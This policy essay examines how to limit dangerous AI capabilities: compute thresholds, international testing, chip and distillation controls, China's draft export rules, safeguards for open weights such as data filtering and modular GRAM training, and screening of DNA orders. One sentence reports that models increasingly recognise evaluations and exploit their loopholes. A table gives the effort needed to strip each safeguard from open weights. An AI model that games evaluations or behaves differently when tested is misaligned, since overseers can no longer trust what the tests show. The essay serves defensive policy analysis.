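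A threshold based on training compute would also miss some dangerous models. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 far better at hacking than GLM-5.2 by further training the same base model, and AlphaFold needed a small fraction of the compute used for GPT-3. Regulators could instead give every new model a short screening test, but they would have to screen many more models.

Tests for dangerous abilities are getting less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Open-weight models are even harder to test, because the tester has to estimate what a model could do after a skilled user has removed its safeguards and trained it further, perhaps with methods not yet invented.

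The largest gap in these proposals is jurisdiction. A US law could stop an American company from publishing weights, but not Chinese companies such as Moonshot or Z.ai. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible, because a pandemic would threaten China as well.

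There are some signs that the two governments are willing to cooperate. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China's commerce ministry has said it wants to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. But governments give up much less control by exchanging warnings about incidents than by letting foreigners influence which models their companies may publish. It might be more realistic for each country to test its own models by agreed methods. Foreign experts could check the results by repeating the tests on the published weights, but by then it would be too late to stop the release.

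### Limits on chips and distillation

Amodei also wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling. These measures would slow independent development. He argues that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than the United States, and that fewer chips would also mean fewer strong models beyond the reach of US law. His main concern here is authoritarian governments rather than criminals. He fears that such a government could gain permanent military superiority from a model it never releases, a risk that managed access does not address.

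According to AsiaOne, US chip controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds. The effect of the controls is hard to separate from US companies' other advantages.

A chip shortage delays a rival without stopping it, because the computing needed to match a given model falls over time. As a rough guide, the computing needed for one standard image-recognition result halved about every nine months. At that rate, a developer with half the leader's computing would match a given model nine months later, and one with a tenth would need about two and a half years. Open-weight models have taken four to seven months to catch up in hacking, so either their developers have more than half the leaders' computing, or they make up for the shortage by learning from the leaders and training more efficiently. Chip controls may still lengthen the lag,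 but they can't do much about models that already exist.

They could also make mandatory testing harder to agree on, because the United States would be asking China to accept common rules for releasing models while trying to keep Chinese developers behind.

Action against large distillation campaigns would make it harder for rivals to train on a stronger model's answers. The open letter's signatories defend distillation as an ordinary technique but accept "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying, and Amodei says this is the same measure he supports. He does not specify the penalties. A US court would have trouble enforcing a judgment against a company in China, and resellers can open new accounts.

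The benefit depends on how much distillation contributes, which is still disputed. No independent study appears to have measured how much delay chip controls or action against distillation would add.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would prohibit exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The prohibited group includes AI that generates and alters malicious code, while AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would need a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China would also prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on the country's most sensitive data.

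A transcript of the commerce ministry's explanation, 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), shows how the rules would treat a model that contains restricted technology:

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an API, website or app | Not covered |
| Supplies a small version that runs on the user's own device | Not covered |
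| Publishes the model as open source | Automatic licence, in most cases as soon as the developer files |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| Installs the model on other servers abroad | Ordinary export licence |

Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, is exempt altogether.

The rules are backwards for preventing misuse, because a developer needs permission to install a model for one identifiable foreign bank but gets an almost automatic licence to give the weights to everyone. They make more sense as industrial policy, since the ministry wants to support open-source development and popular open models help Chinese companies win users abroad.

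The registration rules took effect immediately, before the final list. A state-media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. A six-day delay is too short to affect the lag much. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the same account said AI companies could continue their commercial efforts "as usual".

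The ministry's explanation leaves open whether a general model that is very good at hacking, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, could count as prohibited malicious-code technology. If it does, the draft could stop some of the releases that worry other governments. But an automatic licence mainly helps with record-keeping, and nothing suggests that Beijing intends to use the prohibition to block such releases.

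China could end the exemption. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Chinese companies publish the leading open-weight models, so ending the exemption could lengthen the lag more than an American developer could by vetting its customers. Beijing would probably do this to keep an advantage for itself, though, and developers in other countries could eventually publish similar models.

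### Making open weights safer

Technical safeguards would let a company release most of a model's abilities while leaving out a dangerous one. Ordinary refusal training is a poor basis for this because it trains a model to refuse requests without removing the underlying knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes such methods as plausible only where users reach the model through an interface the developer monitors.

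EleutherAI and its collaborators instead removed dangerous biological material from the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Filtering the data made the models substantially resistant to this retraining, and it outperformed existing safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

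By the usual rule of thumb, that attack takes about 12 billion billion calculations, which one modern accelerator can do in less than a day. The result is therefore good evidence that filtering would stop a hobbyist, but weaker evidence that it would stop a state or a company that could spend a thousand times as much. Finding enough suitable text may be harder than paying for the computing. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool.

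Moonshot has tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Filtering lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own exploitation test, but the model still performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Filtering may work less well for hacking than for biology, because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill applied to a harmful end, and a model can improve that skill by practising. A few missing facts about a pathogen could be harder to replace.

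Another approach alters a finished model so that further training cannot easily restore a skill. These safeguards have a poor record and often hide a skill without removing it. In 2024, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere re-examined two leading methods and found that small changes to an attack could defeat them.

Modular training keeps sensitive knowledge separate from the start. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method called GRAM, which adds a small group of extra neurons to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model is trained on virology text, it can use everything it has learned to predict the next word, but training changes mostly or only the virology neurons. Deleting those neurons afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

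The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on general text plus four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Each subject made up about 0.25 percent of the data. The researchers could keep or delete each of four groups of neurons, so one training run produced 16 versions of the model. Deleting a group worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and general ability stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

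Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the deleted subject, and the less it recovered after retraining. However, the larger models were still better at the deleted subject than the smaller ones. A very large model might therefore keep enough ability to be dangerous after losing most of its specialised knowledge.

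GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the data. This matters in practice because nobody can reliably label every dangerous page in a training set. Anthropic's earlier version of the idea, SGTM, increased training compute by about 5 percent, according to the blogger Berkowitz.

The table compares how much effort it took to undo each method in published tests.

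| Method | Largest model in these tests | Effort needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 70 billion weights | Under $200 of computing |
| Unlearning after training | 800 million | A small amount of retraining restored nearly everything |
| Filtered training data | 6.9 billion | Substantial resistance to 300 million tokens of retraining |
| SGTM | A small model trained on Wikipedia | About seven times as much retraining as for an unlearning method |
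| GRAM | 5 billion | About the same as for filtered data |

These tests of filtering and modular training all used models far smaller than current frontier models. Kimi K3, for example, has 560 times as many weights as the largest GRAM model. The GRAM researchers also measured how well the model predicted text, not whether it could help someone with a real task. They have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate cleanly. No Claude model uses the method, and Anthropic isn't sure one ever will.

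If modular training works at scale, developers could use it to combine open release with managed access. A company could publish the model without its virology neurons and let approved laboratories use the full version on the company's computers. Anyone could run the public version privately, but someone without approval who wanted the virology capability would have to steal the missing part or rebuild it. But the method protects only against models whose developers choose to use it.

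### Screening DNA orders

Some controls work regardless of which model an attacker has. A person usually needs synthetic DNA to make a virus from its published genome, and specialised companies manufacture this DNA to order. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, checks who the customer is, and holds suspicious orders for expert review. These checks work the same way whether the customer got instructions from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

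Such controls may also give the authorities time to act on a suspicious order, because a biological attack takes weeks or months and requires physical materials. Hackers have no comparable supplier, since they need little more than a computer and an internet connection. The nearest equivalents are protections on the target's side, such as logins that resist phishing.

Current screening of DNA orders has serious gaps. In a 2023 test, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them. AI may also help people design dangerous sequences that don't resemble known ones. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening software missed many toxins redesigned by AI. After updates, the software still missed about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work.

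The first failure is easier to fix than the second. Governments can require every company to screen its orders, and can check compliance by placing disguised orders. They can also require manufacturers to build screening into the machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. Companies can share records to stop customers from splitting one order among several of them. An attacker could still look for a supplier in a country without such rules, or start from a natural sample. But even imperfect screening adds a step where unskilled people can fail or get caught, and a capable open-weight model would help them most.

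### Pacing the frontier

The Pacing the Frontier letter of 28 July 2026 calls for the ability to slow the development of leading models, rather than the spread of existing ones. Its signatories ask the US government to support international work on ways, including technical methods and rules, to "deliberately pace the frontier" when AI systems do much of the research. They worry that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

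The letter had 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies soon after publication and 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. In an early count reported by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of the Google group's. Senior researchers signed at much higher rates.

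The signatories did not ask for a slowdown now. thezvi thinks this is why so many people could sign, including some who doubt that a slowdown will ever be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, criticised the wording as too soft for a danger that could include human extinction. Fortune (2026) also described the language as careful and slightly vague.

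Pacing could help defenders if it applied to everyone, because longer gaps between new capabilities could let maintainers work through one backlog of flaws before the next arrived. If only the leaders slowed down, however, managed access would give defenders less time. For example, if the best open-weight models were five months behind and kept improving at the same rate, they would catch up during a five-month pause by the leaders, and defenders given early access would no longer have a head start.

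Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among companies, none of which can risk slowing down alone. Governments face it too. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a good argument against the United States pausing alone, but not against working out how each country could verify that the other had slowed down. Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of the signatories, thinks an agreement could start with just the United States and China.

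Verification is the hard part, because a country can repeat a safety test on published weights but can't easily see how much computing power is used for research in a foreign company's data centres.

### If open equivalents arrive within six months

If every restricted model had an open equivalent within six months, as has roughly been the case in hacking, chip controls and action against distillation would have failed to secure a longer delay. They might still be worth having if they kept the delay from shrinking to two months, but defenders could not plan on having more than six.

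Mandatory testing and safer open weights could limit dangerous use after the delay ends, because they affect what developers publish. An open model could match a restricted one in programming and mathematics but lack its skill in virology. This would work only if nearly every capable developer complied. If five developers could each publish an equivalent model, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of removing the dangerous skill, the chance that all five would remove it is 33 percent. Chinese participation therefore matters more than further improving the methods.

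Pacing that slowed everyone equally would not change the six-month lag, but it would help defenders by giving them fewer new capabilities to prepare for each year.

Controls outside the model would matter most, since they don't depend on restricting who can use it. Against hacking, this means installing patches sooner and limiting what an intruder can reach. Against biological threats, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks faster. A six-month delay is too short to pass a screening law, equip the companies and test whether they comply, so governments need to do this before a restricted model gains the dangerous skill.
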